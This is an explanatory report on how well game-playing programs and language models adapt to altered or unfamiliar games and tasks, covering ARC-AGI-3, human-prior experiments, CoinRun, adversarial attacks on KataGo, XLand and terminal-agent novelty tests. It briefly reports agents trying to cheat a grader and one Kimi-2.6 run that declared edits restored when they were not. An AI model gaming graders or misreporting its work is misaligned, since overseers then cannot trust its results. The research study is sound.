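Some evidence suggests that the original Duke harness carried over fairly well to other games. If it had worked only on the three games its designers had seen, it could have scored at most 3 ÷ 25 = 12% on the full public set. The ARC Prize leaderboard lists an agent from the same team at 50.2%, a score the team reported itself. That agent may differ from the one in ARC Prize's test, but the gap between 12% and 50.2% is too large to dismiss. The 97.1% score establishes the narrower point that Opus 4.6 could read the game screens and send valid moves, so its score of zero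 without a harness must have had another cause.

A harness can help without supplying any knowledge of the test. Some settings, like those in OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, only preserve what a model has learned during a long game. AI companies also tend to train models to use good ideas from harnesses. For example, step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique, and companies later trained models to do it unprompted. It is therefore useful to ask whether a harness would help with unrelated tasks, as searchable notes would but a list of NetHack tips would not.

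### When prior knowledge misleads

Prior knowledge can also lower a score. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 replays of the two models, along with the reasoning they wrote while playing. It first wrote a correct strategy for each public game. AI coding agents then compared the models' reasoning with the strategy to find where it went wrong, and people checked the findings. On the hidden games, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% and Opus 4.7 only 0.18%.

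The models repeatedly treated unfamiliar games as versions of famous ones, including Tetris, Sokoban, Breakout, Frogger and Pong. The game ls20 is about combining keys, but GPT-5.5 mistook it for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes its reasoning: "it could be more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top and a paddle". The model then guessed that an object in the middle of the screen was the ball. In another game, ar25, GPT-5.5 correctly noticed that objects moved as mirror images of each other, but then compared the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi instead of building on this observation.

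Starting from an analogy is reasonable, but these models went wrong by spending their moves on actions that would make sense in the familiar game and by keeping the analogy when those actions did not work. ARC Prize's games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, so a resemblance to Breakout was probably a coincidence of layout.

It is harder to say how much the analogies lowered the models' scores. ARC Prize did not publish a count of them, and the most common error it found was a different one, in which the models noticed what a single action did but failed to work out the general rule behind it. GPT-5.5's reasoning also came from a separate test mode designed to make the model describe its interpretations more explicitly, so it may contain more analogies than the official run did. A model can also mention Breakout without the idea affecting its moves.

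A later model overcame this problem. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar game in a compact notation of its own and used it to plan its moves.

### People rely on prior knowledge too

The Decoder thought that a person who knew Breakout would almost never make GPT-5.5's mistake. But people do depend heavily on what they already know, and Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a simple browser game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink enemy, picks up a key and reaches a door. They told players to finish as fast as possible but did not explain the goal. They then made versions with different graphics and the same layout, so the shortest route never changed. A different group of 120 people played each version.

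| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of pictures | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Textured background, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
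| All of these visual clues removed | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Players had evidently been using their knowledge of keys and doors to guess the goal. Removing more basic clues hurt players' performance even more. When there were no decoys, players could still assume that anything standing out from the background was worth visiting. Infants seem to have a rough idea of separate objects by about two months, long before they recognise particular kinds of object.

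When Dubey and colleagues removed all the clues, players wandered almost at random and many gave up. The researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing. The average of 20 minutes may understate the difficulty if the people who gave up were having the most trouble.

Dubey and colleagues also tested whether the new graphics were simply more confusing to look at, whatever the player knew. They used a program that learns by trial and error and starts with no knowledge of keys or ladders. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish the smaller game with normal graphics and 6,500 with altered graphics, while the program needed about 4 million either way. In further versions, hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the platforms made no significant difference to the program. Only removing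 visual similarity slowed it down, by a factor of nearly two. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the program's type of neural network, which tends by design to treat similar-looking things alike. The results support their main conclusion that people slowed down because they could no longer use their knowledge.

People's knowledge can also mislead them. In another small game, a robot could walk to a princess or explore space that looked empty but contained hidden rewards. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players' mistake resembles GPT-5.5's mistake with Breakout.

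These results weaken the contrast that Chollet and colleagues draw between AI and human reasoning. People may not need specialist knowledge to solve a new puzzle, but they rely on a great deal of basic knowledge and are much slower without it. ARC puzzles are designed to let people use this basic knowledge. A person who solves one quickly is therefore drawing on prior knowledge, although that knowledge is far more general than knowledge of ARC puzzles.

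### Is using knowledge part of intelligence?

If people depend on prior knowledge this much, it seems odd to call it cheating when machines use it. Psychologists have long counted it as part of human intelligence. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. Standard intelligence tests include both abstract pattern questions, which mainly measure fluid ability, and vocabulary questions, which mainly measure crystallised ability. ARC's puzzles and games are meant to measure only fluid ability.

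One can therefore object that a test like ARC ignores a large part of intelligence. An experienced doctor who recognises a rare disease at once shows no less intelligence than a student who works it out from first principles. Choosing the relevant knowledge and seeing how it applies to the patient takes ability. Dubey and colleagues likewise recommend giving learning programs more prior knowledge, or ways to build it up from experience, because starting from scratch every time is inefficient.

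The objection is right that knowledge makes a system more capable and that using it well takes skill. But a score that depends on knowledge is still not good evidence of fluid ability. Cattell thought that people build up crystallised ability by using their fluid ability to learn, so in people crystallised ability is evidence of fluid ability. As with chess, this inference is much weaker for a machine, because a language model can learn from more text than a person could read in many lifetimes.

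### Transfer and recall

Whether reusing knowledge shows any adaptation depends on how much the system has to adjust it. Recall reproduces an answer or procedure stored for the same problem, while transfer applies something learned in one situation to a different one, where the stored answer would not work without changes.

The game with the key and the door shows the difference between transferring knowledge and memorising an answer. Someone who picks up the key first is applying ordinary knowledge about keys to a game they have never seen. In the version with no visual clues, many players reported that they could finish only by memorising the game. If Dubey and colleagues had moved the key and the door, the memorised route would have been useless, but knowing that keys open doors would still have helped. An evaluator can test an AI system the same way, by changing the problem so that the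 remembered answer becomes wrong while the general knowledge still applies. GPT-5.5's Breakout analogy was a poor attempt at transfer because the model did not check whether the knowledge fitted.

Most real cases combine prior knowledge with new reasoning. In the ARC-AGI-3 game m0r0, the player moves two blocks through a maze. GPT-5.5, using the Duke team's later harness, wrote a program to predict how the blocks would move, without being told to. It then found routes of more than 50 moves with breadth-first search, a standard method that checks every one-move plan, then every two-move plan, and so on. The model already knew the search method, but it had to learn the rules of movement from the game, and it added to its program when later levels introduced switches.

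The model scored 100% on m0r0 in all five runs. The game is public, so the model could have seen a solution during training, but it much more likely worked out the rules as it played. It averaged only 34.2% when Fox and colleagues removed its searchable record of past moves, which it would not have needed if it had memorised a solution.

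## What happened when game-playing systems met changed games?

Games are useful for testing how a system handles changes to a familiar problem, because a researcher can alter one detail and keep everything else the same. Since 2017, several groups have run such tests on programs that had learned games by trial and error, and small changes often revealed how narrow the learning had been.

### How a program can learn one game and nothing else

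A reinforcement-learning program chooses its moves with a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action. During training it plays the game many times, and the training method makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In 2015 DeepMind used this approach to train a program that reached the level of a professional games tester on many Atari games, using only the screen image and the score.

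Training favours whatever earns reward in the game at hand. Suppose one Breakout policy predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, while another has learned whether to press left or right for each of many thousands of screen images. If both catch every ball, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the one that predicts. If a programmer then raises the paddle by a few pixels, the predicting policy still works, but the other gets images it wasn't trained on.

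Real neural networks fall somewhere between these extremes. To find out where, researchers compare two averages:

generalisation gap = average reward on training levels − average reward on new levels

An evaluator who tests a program on the same level it practised on cannot see this gap, however large it is.

### Small changes to Breakout

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained programs on ordinary Breakout and then tested them on altered versions without further training. In one version the paddle sat slightly higher. Others put a wall in the middle of the screen, made the target bricks reappear in random places, or removed the bricks and launched three balls for the player to keep in play. The ball and paddle behaved as before in every version.

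The researchers, who worked at the AI company Vicarious, compared A3C, then a leading reinforcement-learning method, with their own Schema Network, which learns cause-and-effect rules about objects, such as which colours of brick give a reward when the ball hits them. It then plans backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. On ordinary Breakout the Schema Network averaged 36.3 points.

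| Altered version | A3C, screen image only | A3C, image plus object information | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised paddle | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Juggling three balls | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

A3C did much worse than the Schema Network on every version, and Kansky and colleagues conclude that it had not recognised what the versions had in common. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they did not report A3C's score on ordinary Breakout. Without that score, nobody can calculate the adaptation gap, which is the success rate on the original task minus the success rate on the changed one. A3C also had only 200,000 frames of practice, compared with 50 million per game in DeepMind's 2015 Atari work, so it may never have become good at even this simplified Breakout.

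Another of their experiments avoids part of this problem. Bricks of six colours gave a point and bricks of two colours took one away, and they appeared in random positions during training. The researchers trained the Schema Network and two forms of A3C until they stopped improving. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good side and averaged 5.8 points, while the two forms of A3C showed no preference and averaged −3.8 and 1.6. A3C had practised with every colour, so lack of practice is a weak explanation for its scores.

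The researchers helped the Schema Network by giving it a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. It learned nothing further from extra training on the version with the wall, because the rules it already had were enough. It transferred those rules rather than adapting, and they would have failed if the researchers had changed how the ball bounced.

### Thousands of levels of the same game

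Testing a system on a few hand-made variants of a game can show that it fails when the game changes, but not how much variety in training would prevent the failure. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI studied how much variety is needed in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using a game called CoinRun. The player runs and jumps from left to right past gaps and monsters to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could make as many as they liked and keep some out of training for testing.

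In "Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning", agents trained for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels of the game CoinRun, and were then tested on levels they had never played. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much worse on the new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and some of this gap remained even at 16,000. Agents that trained on an unlimited supply of levels did best on the new ones. The gap is less surprising given that agents averaged 2.56 million steps on each level when they had 100 levels, and 16,000 steps on each even when they had 16,000, which is enough practice to learn the quirks of particular levels.

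CoinRun is one game, so Cobbe and colleagues followed it in 2020 with Procgen, a set of 16 small games, each with a level generator. The agents overfitted small training sets in almost all of the games, and they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. Few people would need to practise thousands of levels of a platform game before they could play a new one.

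In these experiments, the difference between scores on training levels and scores on new levels shrank as the training sets grew. Memorising becomes less useful as the number of levels grows, and at some point a rule such as "jump before a gap" earns more points than any collection of remembered screens. A large difference in scores is therefore at least as much evidence of inadequate training data as of a weak learning method.

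### The opponent that beat KataGo

In Go, researchers kept the rules and board the same and changed only the opponent. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, and it is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The second program could use KataGo's neural network to predict its replies, and it learned whichever tactics worked.

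The first trick, in late 2022, exploited the scoring. KataGo passed when it estimated that it had won, which ended the game before it had secured its territory under the computer rules in use. Many Go players considered this a technicality, so the team blocked the trick and trained a new attacker, which exposed a more serious weakness.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won some when KataGo made 10 million visits per move, where each visit is one more step of looking ahead. Extra search did not eliminate the mistake, probably because KataGo evaluates the positions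 it searches with the same network.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned to carry out the attack without computer help and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based player. Pelrine also beat other superhuman Go programs this way, so the weakness was not limited to KataGo.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to the training data, and the researchers tried again. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) gives the results:

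| KataGo version | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, after the developer added positions from the newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |

The defences helped, since these win rates are well below the original 97%. But each time, the researchers could adapt an old attacker into one that worked, using a variation on the same ring. The team also tried repeated rounds of training against fresh attackers, and a different type of neural network. None of these defences withstood a newly trained attacker.

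### What the Go losses show

KataGo can lose to the attacking programs and still be the stronger player in any ordinary sense. Human amateurs easily beat those programs, and KataGo beats the amateurs. A rating averages a player's results against the opponents it usually meets, so a highly rated player can still do very badly against an unusual one.

The existence of a strategy that beats KataGo is modest evidence about its intelligence, because people have weaknesses too, and nobody can look for them by playing millions of practice games against a frozen copy of a human champion. What happened after the strategy was discovered is more informative. The capturing rule is the same for a ring as for any other group, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* notes that humans find the various ring shapes easy to handle. KataGo instead seems to have judged groups by patterns learned from games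 against itself, which would rarely have contained large rings.

A human champion who lost twice in this way would look for the cause. KataGo's network does not change between games, so it kept losing to the same strategy until its developer retrained it, much as IBM's engineers had adjusted Deep Blue between matches. Even then, it learned less than a person would have, because slightly different rings still beat it. To test whether a system adapts, an evaluator should therefore play it again after it loses and see whether its play changes.

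### Training on millions of tasks

Very varied training might produce systems that can adapt, even if fixed training produces narrow skill. DeepMind tested this idea in XLand, a simulated 3D world where a program generates the terrain, the other players and the goals. One goal might be to stand near a purple cube, and another to keep an opponent away from it. The agent receives its goal as an input, and the training process keeps selecting tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for it.

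According to DeepMind's 2021 account, each agent in the final generation had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds during 200 billion training steps. These agents earned at least some reward on every generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for a person. They could also take part in games that people had designed and kept out of training, including hide and seek and capture the flag. Earning some reward is a low bar, and the agents did not have to work out the goal, but KataGo's training included nothing comparable.

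The Adaptive Agent, which Jakob Bauer and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2023, faced a harder problem. In its version of XLand, objects can transform when they touch, and the agent often does not know the rules for this. For example, a yellow sphere that touches a purple cube might turn into a black pyramid that the agent needs. The agent gets several attempts at each task. The world resets between attempts, but the agent remembers them. The network's weights stay fixed during the test, so the agent can improve only by using what it remembers.

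On tasks that people had written by hand and withheld from training, the agent tried combinations, remembered the results and used them in later attempts. Its scores rose within a few minutes, about as fast as those of human players on the same tasks. The agent adapted during the task, so reinforcement learning can produce more than fixed habits.

Recent work with larger models supports the same conclusion. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Game2Player project turned web games into 568 training environments. Training in them raised a fairly small model's progress on a separate set of games from 30.0% to 53.1%.

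### Are new levels new environments?

A new CoinRun level has an unfamiliar layout, but the agent has already practised the controls, rules and goal, so by the definition used so far it is an unseen problem in a known environment. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, reserving the term "novel game" for games whose rules, objects or goals are initially unknown, hidden or changing, so that the player must discover them by acting. Luo and colleagues likewise classify Procgen as a test of generalising to new levels, not new games.

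Changed games differ in how much of the original they keep. A new map usually keeps the same rules. A different mode of the same Atari game can change the rewards or how enemies move, and Luo and colleagues cite 2018 experiments in which policies failed after such modest changes. A different game can change everything, although a program may still get by on general navigation skills without understanding the new rules.

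XLand is the difficult case because its generator varies the rules themselves. DeepMind estimates that the version used for its Adaptive Agent contains about 10^40 possible tasks. Training can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so the agent cannot have been recalling solutions. But every task has the same simulated physics and controls, and every hidden rule specifies what results when certain objects meet. The agent had learned how to experiment in a world where it always made sense to push objects together. Its developers knew the whole family of tasks in advance, though not each task, and in Chollet's view this limits how far such a result generalises.

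Ying and colleagues make related criticisms of benchmarks that hide the rules. They consider the games a step forward but often too simple in structure, and they object that evaluators usually record the final score instead of how quickly and how well the agent learned how the game works. Their point about simplicity seems fair to XLand, but their point about scores applies less to the Adaptive Agent, because its researchers measured improvement from one attempt to the next.

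Luo and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which researchers trained 120 versions of a game-playing model, varying the amount of data, the diversity of the game worlds and the size of the model. Training on more diverse worlds helped in related worlds but brought only limited gains in distant ones. Interface skills, such as using the keyboard and mouse, transferred widely, but knowledge of how a particular world worked transferred only to similar worlds.

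Damian Machlanski and co-authors propose a stricter test in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024). Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which nobody can assign odds. Under their proposal, agents would face unannounced rule changes, so that neither the agents nor their developers could prepare for a known range of possibilities. A program that generates rule changes cannot fully meet this demand once developers have studied the program.

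### Can AI learn a new video game as a person does?

In 2026 Julian Togelius, a New York University computer scientist who has long studied games and AI, and several colleagues published a paper arguing that AI still cannot beat an unfamiliar video game. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises their argument. Reinforcement learning needs millions or billions of practice games and produces systems that are expert only in exactly what they practised. Programs that plan ahead, as in chess, are more general but need a fast, accurate simulator, which few video games provide. Language models do badly on unfamiliar games, and their successes on famous ones often rely on software built specially for the game.

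The researchers treat programming as an exception that supports their case. They describe it as a game with clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback, and say models have mastered it because they trained on so much of it. On this view, a model that repairs software well is performing well in a known environment.

According to the paper, which Popular Science quoted in *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, a language model faces "almost certain failure" in a game it has not seen before. The researchers propose a test in which one system plays any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store after no more practice than a person would need, which might be tens of hours per game for a skilled player. They call this a challenge "we are nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting".

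Popular Science compares the roughly four million keyboard actions, or 37 hours of play, that a program needed to finish a game with the ten hours or less that a person takes to learn new mechanics. Dubey and colleagues also reported four million actions for their small game, which people finished in about 3,000. The two figures probably come from the same experiment. If so, people were more than a thousand times as efficient as the program, not about four times, as the article's comparison suggests.

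The pessimism about language models was reasonable when Togelius and colleagues wrote. Togelius had also worked on *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests language models on arcade-style games, using a special description language that makes new games quick to write. In NYU Tandon's interview *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, he summed up the models' results on games by saying, "They absolutely suck. All of them."

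An independent experiment came close to the test they proposed. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a language model, with human corrections, to build simplified versions of 100 popular games from the App Store and Steam. The researchers gave 106 people two minutes on each of ten games and compared their results with those of seven AI models. The models received a description of each game, and the game paused every second while they chose their next moves. The best model, from a group that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, reached 8.5% of the median human score.

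The models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games, and on most of the others they reached 10% to 30% of the human level. Ying and colleagues averaged the games with a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply, and they counted any score below 1% as 1%. Under this method, a model that scored 20% on two thirds of the games and zero on the rest would average about 7%. With a floor of 0.1%, it would average about 3%. The experiment is good evidence that the models of early 2026 were far behind people, but the 8.5% average depends partly on how the researchers counted very low scores.

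Later results in 2026 made the claim of "almost certain failure" outdated. Luo and colleagues report that a system called Twin solved 179 of 183 levels in ARC-AGI-3. Twin writes a program to simulate an unfamiliar game and corrects the program based on what happens in the game. This shows Twin can learn at least some new games, although these games are small and turn-based.

Progress on commercial games is harder to interpret. Four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft by defeating its final boss, the Ender Dragon, in about 27 hours, starting from a random world on the Easy setting and writing 2,783 small programs. The time is within the tens of hours that Togelius and colleagues would allow a person. But it was a single run, the agents acted through a programming interface instead of a keyboard and mouse, and the internet is full of advice about Minecraft. The run is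 evidence that the agents can carry out a very long plan in a known game, but it is hardly evidence of whether they can learn a new one.

An earlier system did well with the help of a written rulebook. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and Lazaro-Gredilla (2026) had a language model turn a game's rules into a working simulator, which a planning program then used to choose moves. Across ten games, four of them invented for the study, this method matched or beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine. The system built its own simulator, which partly answers the objection that planning needs a simulator nobody has. However, as Luo and colleagues note, it received the rules in plain language along with some recorded play, so it did not have to discover them.

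Speed remains a clear weakness. Luo and colleagues cite a comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol, a large general model from OpenAI, and Gamer, a much smaller model trained on gameplay, on four sets of games. When the games paused to let the models think, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52.1 and Gamer 33.9. When the games kept running, GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 17.6 and Gamer only to 29.5. On another benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, beat a faster model in five of six types of game when the games paused for the models to respond. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 out of 100, against 13.5 for the faster model.

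Most of the popular games in Togelius and colleagues' proposed test do not wait for the player, so a general model could understand a new game well and still lose. An evaluator who wants to measure learning should run each game both in real time and with pauses while the model decides what to do. A model that fails even with the pauses has probably not worked out how to play, whereas one that fails only in real time may be too slow.

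## Do language models adapt when a familiar task is altered?

A program that has learned only one game has few other methods to try when the game changes. Language models are trained on text about nearly every subject, so when a familiar method stops working, they have often learned another that would work. To use it, they have to detect the change and switch from the method they started with.

### Altered exam questions

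Early tests of this kind changed questions instead of environments. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on familiar tasks under unfamiliar conditions, such as adding numbers in base 9, where 5 + 7 is 13 because the 1 stands for nine. Anyone who understands carrying in ordinary addition can do this with a little care. GPT-4 usually answered simple questions showing that it understood the changed condition, but it still did substantially worse than on the ordinary tasks. The models mostly beat chance, so they had some general ability, but less than their ordinary scores suggested.

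In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 school mathematics word problems from a popular benchmark and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In another variant, they added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%.

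That conclusion went further than the data. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models on the versions with new names and numbers. A model that struggles with a problem will tend to fail many of its 50 versions, so the results are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. After allowing for this, they found a statistically significant change in only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers, and allowing for that removed the effect in four of the eight. One small model, phi-2, did no worse on the new versions when it could write a program to do the sums, so it probably struggled with the arithmetic rather than the method.

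These results do not rule out the same weakness in the other 12 models, because with only 100 original problems, a drop of a few points is hard to tell from chance. For two models, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except that the models were repeating patterns from their training data.

All the models they re-tested were small. Every recent model tested in *MathRobust-LV* (2025) still did worse on the GSM-Symbolic problems than on the originals, but the drop has since become much smaller in stronger models. For *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), Golsefid made 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 98% of the originals. It still scored between 96% and 99% when Golsefid reworded the problems, added typing errors, changed the layout or added irrelevant detail, on a measure that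 gives the most weight to the most heavily altered versions. The weaker GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 65% on the versions with irrelevant detail.

Golsefid also wrote problems with impossible premises. The three commercial models pointed this out only 7% or 8% of the time. Otherwise they did the arithmetic and returned a number. Some of these answers may reflect politeness towards a badly written exercise, but they suggest that a model can be very good at solving a reworded problem and still answer one whose premise is impossible.

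School problems also give the model all the information at the start. The model never sees a method fail and has to rethink, so these tests cannot show whether it adapts to evidence it meets along the way.

### Changing the computer and keeping the task

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests terminal agents, which are language models that work by typing commands into a computer's text console. The paper defines an "environmental novelty" as a change to the environment (the files, tools and settings) that breaks an assumption behind a successful attempt. The instruction and the grading standard stay the same, the task remains solvable, and nobody tells the agent about the change.

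In one task, the agent has to count the lines in log files that contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. Usually a standard search command does this. Singh and colleagues' altered version stores the same text in a different encoding, UTF-16, which puts a zero byte after each letter. The search command then reports zero matches without an error message. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and got the right counts. In another, the larger GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated the search and reported that the words were absent.

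A random change to a computer would often make no difference or make the task impossible. The researchers therefore built a pipeline called AGNI, short for Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection, to find changes that matter. GPT-5.5 does the work at every stage:

1. It attempts each original task eight times, and AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. It reads the attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as a folder that accepts new files or a search command that works.
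3. It proposes changes that would make one of these assumptions false. A change can affect what the agent sees, which tools it has, what it may do or how commands behave.
4. It builds the altered environment and writes a solution that works there.

AGNI then filters the altered tasks. It keeps a task only if the new solution succeeds in the altered environment and the original solution fails there. GPT-5.5 must also solve the task in at least one of eight fresh attempts, without being told what changed. All its successful attempts must show a response to the change, and AGNI rejects the task if GPT-5.5 tries to cheat the grader in any attempt.

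Singh and colleagues selected 345 pairs of original and altered tasks: 140 from the Endless Terminals collection, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.5 rated how likely the changes were to arise in practice and gave 72% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5.

### What the models lost

The main measure is the adaptation gap between the original and the altered tasks. A second measure, the disclosure gain, uses a version of the altered task in which the instruction describes the change but does not suggest what to do about it:

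disclosure gain = success on altered tasks with the change described − success on altered tasks without the description

Seven models attempted each task five times, all with the same harness. On Endless Terminals, average success was 84.1% for the original tasks and 53.4% for the altered ones. The averages for TB-Lite were 63.6% and 37.6%, and those for Terminal-Bench 2 were 56.2% and 39.8%. Every model lost ground on every set. These are the results for Endless Terminals, where the last column divides the gap by the original score:

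| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Adaptation gap (points) | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 63% |

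GPT-5.4-mini scores 5 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but 12 points lower on the altered ones. Anyone choosing between them by their scores in the known environment would have picked the model that copes worse with change. The order of GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also reverses.

The way Singh and colleagues chose the pairs may have exaggerated the reversal between GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used GPT-5.4-mini and a weaker model to sort candidate pairs by how much harder the change made the task, then drew from each difficulty group. If this gave extra weight to pairs that GPT-5.4-mini found unusually hard, it would have lowered that model's score more than the others'. This selection effect would not explain why GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 swap places, although the differences between those two are smaller.

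On all three sets, the four best models on the original tasks are also the four best on the altered ones, and on TB-Lite all seven models rank in the same order. A high score in a known environment therefore goes with better adaptation, but it is a poor guide to which of several strong models adapts best.

More reasoning helped some models on altered tasks. When Singh and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its success rate rose from 41.5% to 61.9%. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high.

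The newest model in the study dates from July 2026 and GPT-5.5 from April, so later models may well have smaller gaps.

### Seeing a problem without solving it

When the instruction described the change, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the adaptation gap on Endless Terminals, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1%. Most of the gap therefore came from tasks that the models could have solved if they had known what was different.

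The agents usually had a chance to find out that the task had been altered. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, read through the attempts step by step and labelled whether each agent treated the evidence as unexpected, worked out the cause and successfully changed its method. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong in almost the same share of attempts (80.6% and 80.0%), but GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 55.3%. GPT-5.5 successfully changed its method in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in 47.1%.

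Grok-4.20 repeated a failed method, or a superficial variation of it, in 40.7% of its attempts, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. Diagnosis seems to matter because changing methods without it is mostly guesswork. Grok-4.20 succeeded 64% of the time when it changed its method after finding the cause of the failure, and 20% of the time when it changed its method without finding the cause. A language model labeled the attempts, so small differences between models mean little, but the difference between 77.5% and 47.1% is large.

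The same model can also adapt to an altered task in one attempt and fail in another. One task asks the agent to restore lost edits to a website, including a new biography, using the version-control program Git. Normally Git flags the conflict between the old and new text and waits for a decision. In the altered version, Git reuses an old decision to keep the old biography and marks the conflict as resolved. It displays a notice of this and still reports a merge error, but the agent can finish without restoring the new text. In two attempts, Kimi-2.6 read the file and recognised that Git had kept the old text. In one, it fetched the new biography from the project's history. In the other, it accepted the conflict as resolved, saved the old biography and declared the edits restored. Kimi-2.6 evidently could adapt here but did not do so reliably.

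### How many failures should it take?

Repeating a failed action sometimes makes sense, because a command can fail when a network is slow and work a moment later. To judge whether an agent gives up too early or too late, an evaluator has to know how likely it is that something has really changed. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a small puzzle world where this probability is known exactly.

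In one puzzle, a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and the agent has a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. On some chests the rule has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so a failed attempt with the key could mean bad luck or a changed rule.

Suppose the agent has one attempt left and believes that the lock has changed with probability p. The hammer succeeds with probability p. The key succeeds only if the lock is normal and the key then works, which has probability (1 − p) × 0.8. Switching to the hammer is better when:

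p > 0.8 × (1 − p), which gives p > 0.8 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.44

The belief p rises with each failure. If 5% of chests have changed, then out of 1,000 chests 50 have changed and 950 are normal. The key fails on all 50 changed chests each time, but on only a fifth of the remaining normal ones:

| Failures of the key | Changed chests | Normal chests where the key has failed every time | Chance that the lock has changed | Chance that the key works next | Chance that the hammer works next |
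|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 950 | 5% | 76% | 5% |
| 1 | 50 | 190 | 21% | 63% | 21% |
| 2 | 50 | 38 | 57% | 35% | 57% |
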